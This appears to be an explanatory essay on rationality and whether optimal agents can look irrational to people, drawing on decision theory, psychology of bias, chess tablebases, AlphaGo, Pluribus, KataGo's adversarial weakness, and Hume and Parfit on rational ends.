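# Whether highly rational agents can be irrational by human standards

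## What does it mean to call an agent rational or irrational?

A rational agent has good grounds for its beliefs and acts well on them. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists define rationality differently. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the four fields. Computer scientists mostly look for the best outcome, economists for the choice that maximises utility, and philosophers for sound reasoning. Psychologists have long disagreed about what rationality is, in a dispute known as the "rationality wars".

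The differences matter when asking whether a very capable person, animal or machine could pursue its goals as well as possible and still do things that people would call mistaken, absurd or mad. Calling such a decision-maker "super-rational" means only that it is extremely rational. The term is unrelated to "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that equally rational players should cooperate because each can expect the others to make the same choice.

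### Agents, objectives and gambles

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a physical thing that we choose to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, whether or not it thinks. Both a chess program and a foraging bird qualify. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Its objective is what its behaviour aims at or what somebody scores it by, and these can differ. A person's objective is usually something the person wants, but Russell and Subramanian place the objective outside the agent, as part of the problem the designer has to solve. An agent can therefore do well by an objective that it doesn't represent internally.

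An objective that assigns a number to each outcome is a utility function. Few choices have certain outcomes, so the usual way to compare options is by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a convenient pair of gambles. Gamble A gives an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Gamble B has the same two outcomes, but the chance of losing is two in three. If utility is simply money, then:

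- A is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5
- B is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0

So A is the better choice, even if the agent takes it and loses.

Now suppose the gambler is a traveller whose last €10 is her bus fare home. Losing it means a night in the station, which she rates at −40. She still rates winning €20 at 20 and walking away at 0. Gamble A is now worth −10 and gamble B −20, so she should refuse both. An onlooker who counts only euros will think she has turned down a good bet for no reason.

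### Means, ends and beliefs

That arithmetic does not test whether the objective is sensible. Philosophers therefore distinguish instrumental rationality, which is choosing good means to one's ends, whatever they are, from substantive rationality, which is having reasonable ends, if anyone can judge ends that way.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows how far apart the two can come. A madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will do it. In intending to press the button he is perfectly coherent. On the theory that reasons come from desires, he even ought to press it, while on the theory that they come from what is independently of value, he presumably ought not. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, states the common reaction: if the means to an end would be "wicked or crazy",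 one ought not to take them. He also notes the rival suggestion that instrumental rationality might be all the practical rationality there is. Either way, someone who calls the madman irrational is complaining about his end, and better planning on his part would not answer the complaint. (The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, would rule out the hope that planning skill brings good ends along with it.)

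Judging a belief is also different from judging an action based on it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her intention fits her desire and her belief, though it is a very bad one to act on. Whether she was irrational depends on whether she had good grounds for the belief. If the label said gin, she did, and she was just unlucky. If the bottle stank of petrol, her fault was in believing it contained gin, and the pouring merely followed from that belief.

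Irrational beliefs can also be harmless. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She is plainly irrational, because those beliefs cannot all be true together, but she may still cook the rest of dinner very well.

### Rationality with limited time and computing power

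Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, has spent much of his career studying what to require of an agent that has limited time to think. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the list that Russell and Norvig use.

**Perfect rationality** means maximising expected utility with every action, given the information the agent has. This requires working out the best action in no time at all, which is why Russell and Subramanian say that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

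**Calculative rationality** requires an agent to eventually produce what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate, however long that takes. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the correct move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would always lose on time in a tournament.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed **bounded rationality** as a theory for agents with limited knowledge and limited ability to reason. Such agents "satisfice", meaning they set a level that counts as good enough and take the first option that reaches it, as a driver takes the first parking space within a short walk of the shops. This describes much human behaviour, but it is incomplete as a standard of rationality because it leaves open where the level should be set. According to Russell and Subramanian, Simon's followers have answered that question only for particular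 problems.

**Bounded optimality** is Russell's own preference. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains it without symbols: a machine has finite speed and finite memory, so only a finite number of programs can run on it, and one of those programs, or a small group of them, does better than the rest. That is the program to aim for. (In the paper with Subramanian the third place on the list belongs to "metalevel rationality", which means choosing the best possible course of deliberation before each decision. The trouble is that this choice is often harder than the original decision.)

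Bounded optimality applies to an agent's whole program across all the situations it will meet, so single acts can look poor even when the program is optimal. Russell and Subramanian give an example with two decision procedures. One takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, while the other takes 7 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. A deadline will fall at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and an agent without an answer by then gets nothing. The slower procedure finishes in time 30% of the time, for an average of 0.21, and the faster one 50% of the time, for an average of 0.25. An agent that can run only one of them should therefore run the faster. When the deadline happens to fall after seven seconds, an observer will correctly see that the agent had time to produce a better answer, but would be wrong to fault the agent for it.

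Calling a choice "optimal" is incomplete without specifying the objective, the information, the available options and the computing limits. Changing any of these can change the verdict. The traveller refuses gamble A because her objective is not money. If she could not refuse, gamble A would be her best choice, since −10 is better than −20. If the gin drinker learns about the petrol, she will put the glass down. If the deadline is fixed at eight seconds, the slower procedure is better.

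### The two standards that people apply

People seldom spell out any of this when they judge behaviour. They use one of two standards, and often shift between them.

The formal standard of rationality consists of the rules of logic, probability and consistent choice (a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should not prefer water to tea). The everyday standard is what a sensible person would do. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, observes that people make such judgments all the time, usually to criticise someone else's thoughts or actions as irrational or to defend their own. These everyday judgments follow no list of rules and depend heavily on what the judge expects of that kind of agent in that situation.

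The theory of rational choice and common sense can disagree about what is rational, and neither is always the better guide. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the modern theory, worried about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so a bettor who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it. Savage thought this was wasteful if computing the digit would cost more than the prize. The common-sense choice is then to guess, and that looks right.

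Conversely, an answer can sound sensible and be wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave several hundred people this problem. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue? People typically answered 80%, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones blue. So only 12 of 29 "blue" reports, about 41%, would be correct.

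### Are people who break the formal rules irrational?

Results like this one made Kahneman and Tversky famous. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active former philosophy student, and many judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The obvious reading is that people depart from logic and probability in regular, predictable ways.

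The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment could show that people are irrational. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2012) is a reprint from *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1981), where it appeared with commentaries from Kahneman, Tversky and many others. Cohen argued that the standard for good reasoning has to come from human intuition. In his view, people make slips in reasoning, as fluent speakers do in grammar, but their underlying competence cannot be at fault, and when subjects and experimenters disagree, the experimenters may be wrong. The cab problem gives his view some support, because to reach the answer of 41% one has to assume a good deal about how witnesses behave that the problem doesn't state.

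Still, the argument seems to prove too much. If shared intuition sets the standard, then by definition there can be no mistake that nearly everyone makes, but the history of gambling very likely includes such mistakes.

A more modest defence is that people may be answering a different question from the one they were asked. After three heads in a row, many expect tails. They also say that heads-heads-heads-tails is likelier than four heads, although the two are equally likely in four tosses of a fair coin. But people see such patterns within longer sequences of tosses. In five tosses, heads-heads-heads-tails appears at least once in 4 of the 32 possible sequences, and four heads in a row in only 3. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued along these lines that limited experience and memory explain the intuition better than a defect of reasoning does.

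Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, raised a third objection. He and his colleagues repeated an experiment in which people had ignored how common two professions were in a group, but this time the subjects drew the descriptions blindly from an urn, and the neglect disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when another researcher reworded the Linda problem to ask how many people out of a group would fit each description, errors fell from 77% to 27%. Gigerenzer also claims that ignoring information can be a strength. One of his rules of thumb, "take the best", compares two options on the most informative clue that separates them and ignores everything else. On many data sets it has predicted new cases better than a standard statistical method, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. Critics reply that somebody first has to rank the clues, and that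 this work should count as part of the effort the rule requires.

Kahneman and Tversky disagreed with Gigerenzer about which standard people should meet, though they called the dispute merely terminological. A rule of thumb that breaks a law of probability can count as a success only if the test is accuracy or survival. Gigerenzer's results establish that breaking such a law is not by itself a failure, but they don't account for every failure. Even when the Linda problem was worded to be easier, more than a quarter of people got it wrong.

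The effects of wording are even harder to excuse. In one study 72% of people preferred a health programme that would save 200 lives for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78% of those who read that version preferred the gamble. Someone who cares only about how many live has no reason to switch. A later paper, *Resource-rational analysis*, tries to explain both the skill and the apparent folly as the best use of limited computing power. The approach is promising, but whether people are doing the best that a brain with such limits could do needs testing case by case.

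### Three claims in one question

Whether a highly rational agent can be irrational by human standards is really three questions, because "irrational" can carry any of these claims:

- The agent only looks irrational, because the observer is wrong about its goals, its information or its situation.
- The agent breaks a norm that people endorse, and yet no other available behaviour would serve its objective better.
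- The agent fails by its own objective, when it had something better to do and the means of finding it.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish between the first two. They use "perceived irrationality" for cases where the observer has misread the agent, like the onlooker who thinks that the traveller wants euros. The other category is behaviour that does depart from perfect rationality but can still be optimal in the right setting. Random action is their clearest example. A program that learns by trial and error will sometimes try a random action instead of the best one it knows, because otherwise it might never discover a better one. An observer who knew its objective exactly could still object that it had given up a reward, but they would be judging that choice by itself rather than as part of all the choices the program will make.

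The ordinary case is an agent that fails by its own objective, and it deserves no less attention. Another of the philosophers' examples is a man who wants his health more than anything but lights a cigarette out of habit. Nobody has misunderstood what he wants, and smoking serves no deeper strategy of his.

It is not always clear whether an agent is irrational or only appears so. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi class the contradictions and false statements of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as perceived irrationality. They argue that training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, while people judge the output for truth and coherence, so the model may be doing well at its own task. That is fair if the task is defined by the training score, but scoring a system on prediction does not show that it aims at prediction. A company that deploys a model to give correct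 answers has also set a different objective, which a false answer fails to meet.

The example also shows that any behaviour can be made to look optimal if the objective is chosen afterwards. One could say that the woman with the bottle wanted petrol all along. Showing that an agent only looks irrational therefore requires evidence of its goals or its information that does not come from the puzzling act itself. Showing that it does well by breaking a norm requires holding the objective fixed and checking that following the norm would have done worse. Showing that it really failed requires identifying an alternative that was better by its own objective and that it could have found with the information and time it had.

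## Why can the best move in a game look like a mistake?

Games are a good place to look for optimal behaviour that people would call foolish, because the rules define the objective and experts can check whether a strange move was good. If a chess move looks terrible, they can play the game out or search the position with a computer. For some endgames, they can look up the provably correct answer.

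### Chess endgames solved backwards from checkmate

The cleanest cases come from endgame tablebases, databases that hold the exact value of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. An ordinary chess program searches forward from the position on the board, and at some point it has to stop and estimate. The program that builds a tablebase starts from checkmate and works backwards:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
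2. It marks the positions where Black is already checkmated.
3. It marks every position where White has a move that leads to one of those. White can mate in one move from there.
4. It marks every position where Black is to move and all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions. Black can't escape from these.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, one move further from mate each time, until a pass adds nothing new.

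White cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked. After a capture, the program looks up the result in the smaller tablebase for the remaining pieces.

Each marked position also gets a number *d*, the moves White needs to give mate:

- With White to move, *d* is 1 plus the smallest *d* among the positions White can reach.
- With Black to move, *d* is the largest *d* among the positions Black can reach.

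White chooses the moves that force mate soonest, and Black chooses the moves that delay it longest. The calculation is just a very long count, with no strategy or estimates involved.

With king and queen against king, symmetry means that only ten squares need considering for the black king. The white king then has at most 60 squares and the queen 62, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements, and no win takes more than ten moves. In endings without pawns, each extra piece multiplies the number of arrangements by about sixty. Programmers completed the tables for all endings with up to seven pieces in 2018 and were still working on eight in 2026.

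ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) describes a famous six-piece ending in which White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. The number in the title is the number of positions with White to move. Only one of them, apart from its mirror images, takes 262 moves to win. White's only winning first move is a king move that threatens nothing, and every other move lets Black draw. On eleven of the first fourteen moves, White has only one move that keeps the win, and much later this happens ten times in a row.

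Someone who plays through the moves will see White make no progress for dozens of moves, then hem in the black knights, then release them for another thirty or forty. Comparing similar starting positions doesn't help explain the moves. If the black king starts one square over, in the corner, the win takes 121 moves, but if it starts on any of three other neighbouring squares, the game is a draw. ChessBase thought it quite likely that nobody would ever understand the point of the moves, though a few decades of hard work might be enough. A grandmaster would wrongly correct a pupil who released those knights.

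Strong players have also faced this kind of play. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, an ending textbooks called a win. His opponent was a tablebase built by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Browne's starting position could be won in 31 moves, but he failed to win it in 50. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

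Even here, "perfect" depends on what the program counts. Tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The 262-move win breaks that limit five times, so Black could claim a draw despite White's perfect play.

A subtler example comes from Lewis Stiller's 1991 analysis of this ending. His program minimised the number of moves to "conversion", meaning a capture that reaches a simpler ending White can also win. The longest win took 243 moves to conversion and 246 to mate. At move 243 of that line White takes a knight, which is optimal by the program's measure, although a check would have led to mate one move sooner. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer computed the distance to mate directly. People had expected a shorter win, but the longest took 262 moves, because Black was now trying to delay mate rather than the first capture.

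Some chess tablebases record only whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss. By that standard, a player in a drawn position can give away a rook for nothing, and the move is as good as any other if the position is still a draw. Something similar happens in Go.

### Why AlphaGo gave away points

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever has surrounded more territory at the end wins. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

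AlphaGo's most famous move is the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol. It put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long thought such a move gives the opponent too much solid territory underneath, and commentators wondered at first if it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and David Silver, who led the project, later said it had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. It played there anyway because its further training against itself and its search of the position led it to rate the move highly. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo, soon called the move beautiful.

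AlphaGo won the game, which is strong evidence against the first reaction that move 37 was a blunder. The win doesn't prove that the move was the best one available, since AlphaGo also won games without playing anything like it.

AlphaGo's other odd habit is easier to explain. When it was ahead it often played moves that gave up points for no visible reason. Its objective was to win, by any margin, so half a point was as good as fifty. Suppose that it has to choose between two moves:

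- A **safe move** wins 99% of the time, by one point.
- A **big move** wins 92% of the time, by twenty points.

If the program loses by one point whenever either move goes wrong, the safe move has an average margin of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 points, and the big move has an average margin of 0.92 × 20 − 0.08 × 1 = 18.32 points. An observer who counts points will therefore see the program giving up more than 17 points on average by choosing the safe move. But for a program designed only to win, the big move would be the mistake, because it loses eight games in a hundred and the safe move loses one.

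People have good reason to go for a larger lead, because they can't calculate their chance of winning to the nearest percent and they know they will make mistakes later. Twenty points protect them against those mistakes. The 99% chance of winning applies only if AlphaGo plays the rest of the game, and an amateur who took over after the safe move might well lose. Taking the points is therefore good advice for human players, and it is wrong only for a player who doesn't need that protection.

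The program doesn't need the points it gave away if its 99% estimate is right, but they might have saved it if it has misjudged the position.

### Bets that poker players had called errors

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, which is another reason a good choice can look bad.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm. It learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without imitating human games. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is one of the forced bets that start each hand). That is a good rate, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

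Poker players have a rude name, the "donk bet", for a certain play. A player who only called in one round of betting opens the next round with a bet, when convention would leave that to whoever was betting before. "Donk" is short for donkey, a bad player. Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus made this bet far more often than professionals do. It also confirmed some folk wisdom, for example that it is usually wrong to enter a hand by just matching the big blind. So the program wasn't simply contrary. It kept one rule of thumb and dropped another, and it made money. (A profit over the whole match doesn't certify each kind of bet, of course. Pluribus could have won in spite of its donk bets.)

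A simplified poker hand shows why single bets are hard to judge. The pot holds $100, and one round of betting is left. Alice has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half, and Bob can't tell which. She can check or bet $100, and if she bets, he can call or fold.

If Alice bets only her good hands, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She wins the $100 pot half the time, for an average of $50. If she also bets half of her worthless hands, she averages $75 whether Bob always folds or always calls. If he always folds, she takes the pot in three deals out of four. If he always calls, her good hands win $200 in half of the deals and her bluffs lose $100 in a quarter of them, for an average of $100 − $25 = $75.

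So bluffing is worth $25 a deal to Alice, whether Bob calls or folds. When he calls a bluff, though, observers see her bet $100 on a hand that could not win. That bet loses money on its own, but it is part of a policy that earns 50% more than the same policy without bluffing. We should judge the whole policy, just as we judge a whole program under bounded optimality rather than its individual acts.

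### Subgoals and limited computation

The moves are oddly hard to follow even after everyone knows they worked. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, offers an explanation. People have little time, little computing power and limited ways to share what they know. They cope partly by breaking problems into parts. A chess player thinks "first trap the knights, then bring up the king" because they can't plan all the way to mate.

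Griffiths sees the use of subgoals as a consequence of limited computation, not a necessary part of intelligence. An agent with enough computing power can plan all the way to the final goal, so its moves don't need to serve a subgoal. It chooses moves that slightly improve its chances many steps later, and there may be no short answer when a person asks what a move is for.

Griffiths's example outside board games is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to prove that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves and go through recognisable stages, such as finishing one side. The short solutions have little of this structure, so somebody watching one might conclude that the solver was lost.

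This explanation fits the 262-move win well. The black knights go free because White was not following a plan in stages, so it never set out to trap them. The explanation fits less well with the idea that all superhuman play must be opaque. Plenty of perfect play looks normal, such as the ten-move wins with a queen, and some of the play that looks alien may have a pattern that people could learn but haven't noticed yet.

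*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested that last possibility with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that mastered chess purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for directions along which the lines of play AlphaZero chose scored higher than the lines it rejected, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from examples and it contained something not already found in human games.

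They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but without verbal explanation. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

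This result is encouraging but small. Each phase had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain is about one more right answer. No comparison group practised on other positions, and a "right" answer meant AlphaZero's answer. A version of the paper published in a journal in 2025 calls the human study preliminary. Still, if examples alone could move world champions towards AlphaZero's choices, some of its moves seemed strange only because they were unfamiliar. People may not be able to learn anything similar from the 262-move win. Nobody knows how much of superhuman play people could learn from in this way, and the proportion probably differs from game to game.

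### What a surprising move should make an observer believe

An observer usually has to judge a move before the game is over, without a tablebase. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, discusses this situation using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed.

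Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's exact actions while still predicting that it will reach its goal. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor told him that he couldn't write that story, and neither could anyone else.

Arbital has a thought experiment about the difference this makes. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

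Now each of them makes a move that you thought very unlikely. If RandomBlue made it, the dice have landed on a move you had good reason to dismiss, and you should expect to win sooner. Deep Blue, however, rated its move above all the others, including the one you thought was best. It has probably found something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner.

According to the article, games as simple as noughts and crosses are an exception. People can already play them perfectly, so a more capable agent cannot surprise them with a better move.

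To say when an observer should defer like this, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two properties. Both are relative to a particular observer and a particular domain:

- An agent is **epistemically efficient** relative to you if you cannot predict any bias in its estimates. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you have no way to know in advance that its guess will be 10% too high.
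- An agent is **instrumentally efficient** relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own objective, as the best strategy that you can think of.

The model for epistemic efficiency is a busy stock market. Prices can be badly wrong, but someone who claims to predict 10% swings in the largest American companies month after month is almost certainly mistaken. The article offers no such everyday model for instrumental efficiency over the real world in general. Companies certainly don't have it, since a firm's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had thought bad for years.

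Suppose somebody predicts that an efficient agent will follow plan X, and you can see a plan Y that would serve its objective better. In the article's example, an imaginary AI wants only to make paperclips, and Y would yield more of them than X. You should conclude that the agent won't follow X, but not that it will follow Y, since it may have a third plan that is better than both. If it follows X anyway, then either Y has a flaw you overlooked or X is better than you thought.

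This reasoning is sound if the agent is efficient and you have its objective right. Someone who believed AlphaGo was maximizing points would have to look for hidden territory behind each of its slack moves, and there isn't any. Evidence of an agent's efficiency and goals has to come from something other than the puzzling move.

Arbital recommends that an ordinary player treat a modern chess program as efficient, because the ordinary player won't find any mistakes in its moves. It doesn't extend this advice to a grandmaster with hours to think, or claim that every move that looks wrong to people must be brilliant. So a grandmaster can reasonably object to an odd move that an ordinary player reasonably accepts.

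### Does anything depend on so strong an assumption?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the article that very few arguments about highly capable AI depend on anything like efficiency. He called this notion of superintelligence a sufficient condition for many interesting phenomena but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". People usually talk about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and he saw nothing special about the point where a system becomes smarter in every way, since neither its economic value nor the problem of making it safe suddenly changes there. He even thought that assuming efficiency made the safety problem easier, because an agent with no weak spots is simpler to reason about than one with uneven abilities.

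The reply on the page partly agrees, conceding that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. But it defends the idea as a quick check on careless predictions, such as that a brilliant AI would stick to plan X when anyone could see that Y was better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* likewise lists efficiency as a sufficient but not necessary condition for an AI to use any tactic that a human can think of.

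Christiano seems right about what the evidence from games supports. Move 37 shows that a program can be better than the experts on a particular move. It doesn't show that the same program is better on every move, and the history of game-playing programs includes some spectacular counterexamples.

### When the strange move was just bad

Chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s had a reputation for ugly moves, but they won anyway. They probably evaluated positions crudely and made up for it by calculating further than their opponents, which would mean that the ugly moves were often weak moves they were strong enough to get away with. Playing well doesn't seem to require ugly moves, since later programs are far stronger and their games look much more natural. Many players find AlphaZero's games beautiful.

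Experts can mistake a random move for a carefully calculated one, as happened in the first game of Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook for no reason that anyone could find. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov's team decided that the machine must have looked twenty or more moves ahead and rejected the natural move because it saw a forced loss. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so it had fallen back on one picked at random.

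In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol played a surprising move, the 78th, and AlphaGo answered it badly. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after its mistake on move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of moves that both looked and were pointless. Spectators who had learned from move 37, two games earlier, to trust its odd moves would have been misled. When every move seems to lose, an agent that maximizes only its probability of winning has little reason to prefer one over another, so it may try moves that work only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply.

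The Go program KataGo is stronger than any human in normal play, but it has a weakness that people can exploit again and again. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program at ordinary Go.

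In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, instead of rescuing it, and its estimated chance of winning stays high until it is nearly too late. A competent human watching the game could see the danger much earlier. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo regularly without help from a computer. The attack also worked against other top Go programs.

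KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. A follow-up study by Tom Tseng and colleagues, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

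So a program can be far better than every human on average and still be reliably worse than an amateur in one kind of position. KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to Pelrine, even though he would almost certainly lose an ordinary game to it. If he says KataGo's last move was a blunder in a position with a ring of stones, there is good reason to believe him.

### How much weight should an expert's objection carry?

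The figures in this example are invented, but its structure applies to any expert who judges an agent's choices. Suppose experts flag 80% of a program's real errors as mistakes. They also flag 5% of its good moves, because some good moves look bad.

If the program errs on 1% of its moves, 1,000 moves contain 10 errors and 990 good moves. The experts flag 8 of the errors and about 50 of the good moves, so only about 14% of the moves they flag are errors. They are excellent judges by most standards, but they are usually wrong when they call one of this program's moves a mistake.

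If the program errs on 10% of its 1,000 moves, it makes 100 errors and 900 good moves. The experts flag 80 of the errors and 45 of the good moves, so a flagged move is an error 80 times out of 125, or 64%. The experts are no better than before, so this percentage has changed only because the program's error rate has.

An objection from these experts multiplies the odds that the move is an error by 80 ÷ 5 = 16, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99. The objection is more likely right than wrong only if the program errs on more than one move in 17, or about 6% of moves.

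The error rate used to judge a move has to match the kind of position on the board. KataGo might err on very few of its moves in normal games but on a large share of them when an attacker is closing in on a ring of its stones. Someone who used the normal rate in both cases would excuse the moves that lose the game. People who distrust algorithms in general may instead assume too high a rate everywhere.

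The experts' accuracy can also fall as a program gets stronger, because its remaining errors are likely to be subtle. If the experts catch only 20% of those errors and still flag 5% of the good moves, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by 4 instead of 16. If 1% of the program's moves are errors, a flagged move is then an error about 4% of the time. The experts not objecting is even weaker evidence that a move is good, since they miss four errors out of five.

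## Can a goal be irrational however well it is pursued?

When people object to a strange move by a Go program, they mean that another move would have been more likely to win. They accept winning as the goal. Outside games, people often object to the goal itself. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man with a talent for mathematics whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on lawns and in park squares. Even if he counts quickly, never loses his place and plans his week to cover as many lawns as possible, most people would find this a senseless way to spend a life, and some would call him irrational.

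That complaint raises three separate questions:

- Can reason criticise the goal at all?
- Would the man change his goal if he understood the criticism?
- How likely is it that anyone, or any machine, would end up with such a goal?

### Hume on reason and desire

The classic argument that reason cannot judge ends comes from David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume says that reasoning either works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects from experience, and that neither kind makes anyone act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will settle a debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the total wouldn't move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move someone who cares about neither.

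Hume infers that reason can't hold a desire back either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and he calls reason "the slave of the passions". He also argues that a desire, unlike a belief, can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything. Being angry, he says, no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

That leaves only two ways for a desire to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. In both cases, Hume thinks the fault lies in the judgment, not the desire. In his view, a man who makes no such error isn't unreasonable even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. The same is true of someone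 who prefers what he admits is his own lesser good, though many people who now follow Hume would not accept this.

Hume also explains why this sounds wrong. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. If Hume is right, an onlooker who thinks the grass counter is irrational is mistaking his own settled preferences for reason. This is a good account of how people could make that mistake, but it doesn't prove that they do.

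### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who seems to pass both of Hume's tests. He cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, since he knows that it will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that the days of the week are only a convention. He is also good at getting what he prefers. If he is still irrational, then Hume is wrong that reason cannot criticise a basic preference.

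The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man, arguing that he looks less irrational when we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, sets out her argument and disputes it. Street considers two versions of the man.

In the first case, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plans to have the pain on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan. He is almost like two people fighting over one body, and the harm that one does to the other may be what bothers us.

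In the second version, he stays indifferent on Tuesdays even while in pain. Street suggests that he would be calm and wouldn't suffer in the usual way, rather like a monk on hot coals. In reply, the post argues that this man's preference isn't really about Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. He avoids suffering as everyone does, but pain happens not to make him suffer on Tuesdays.

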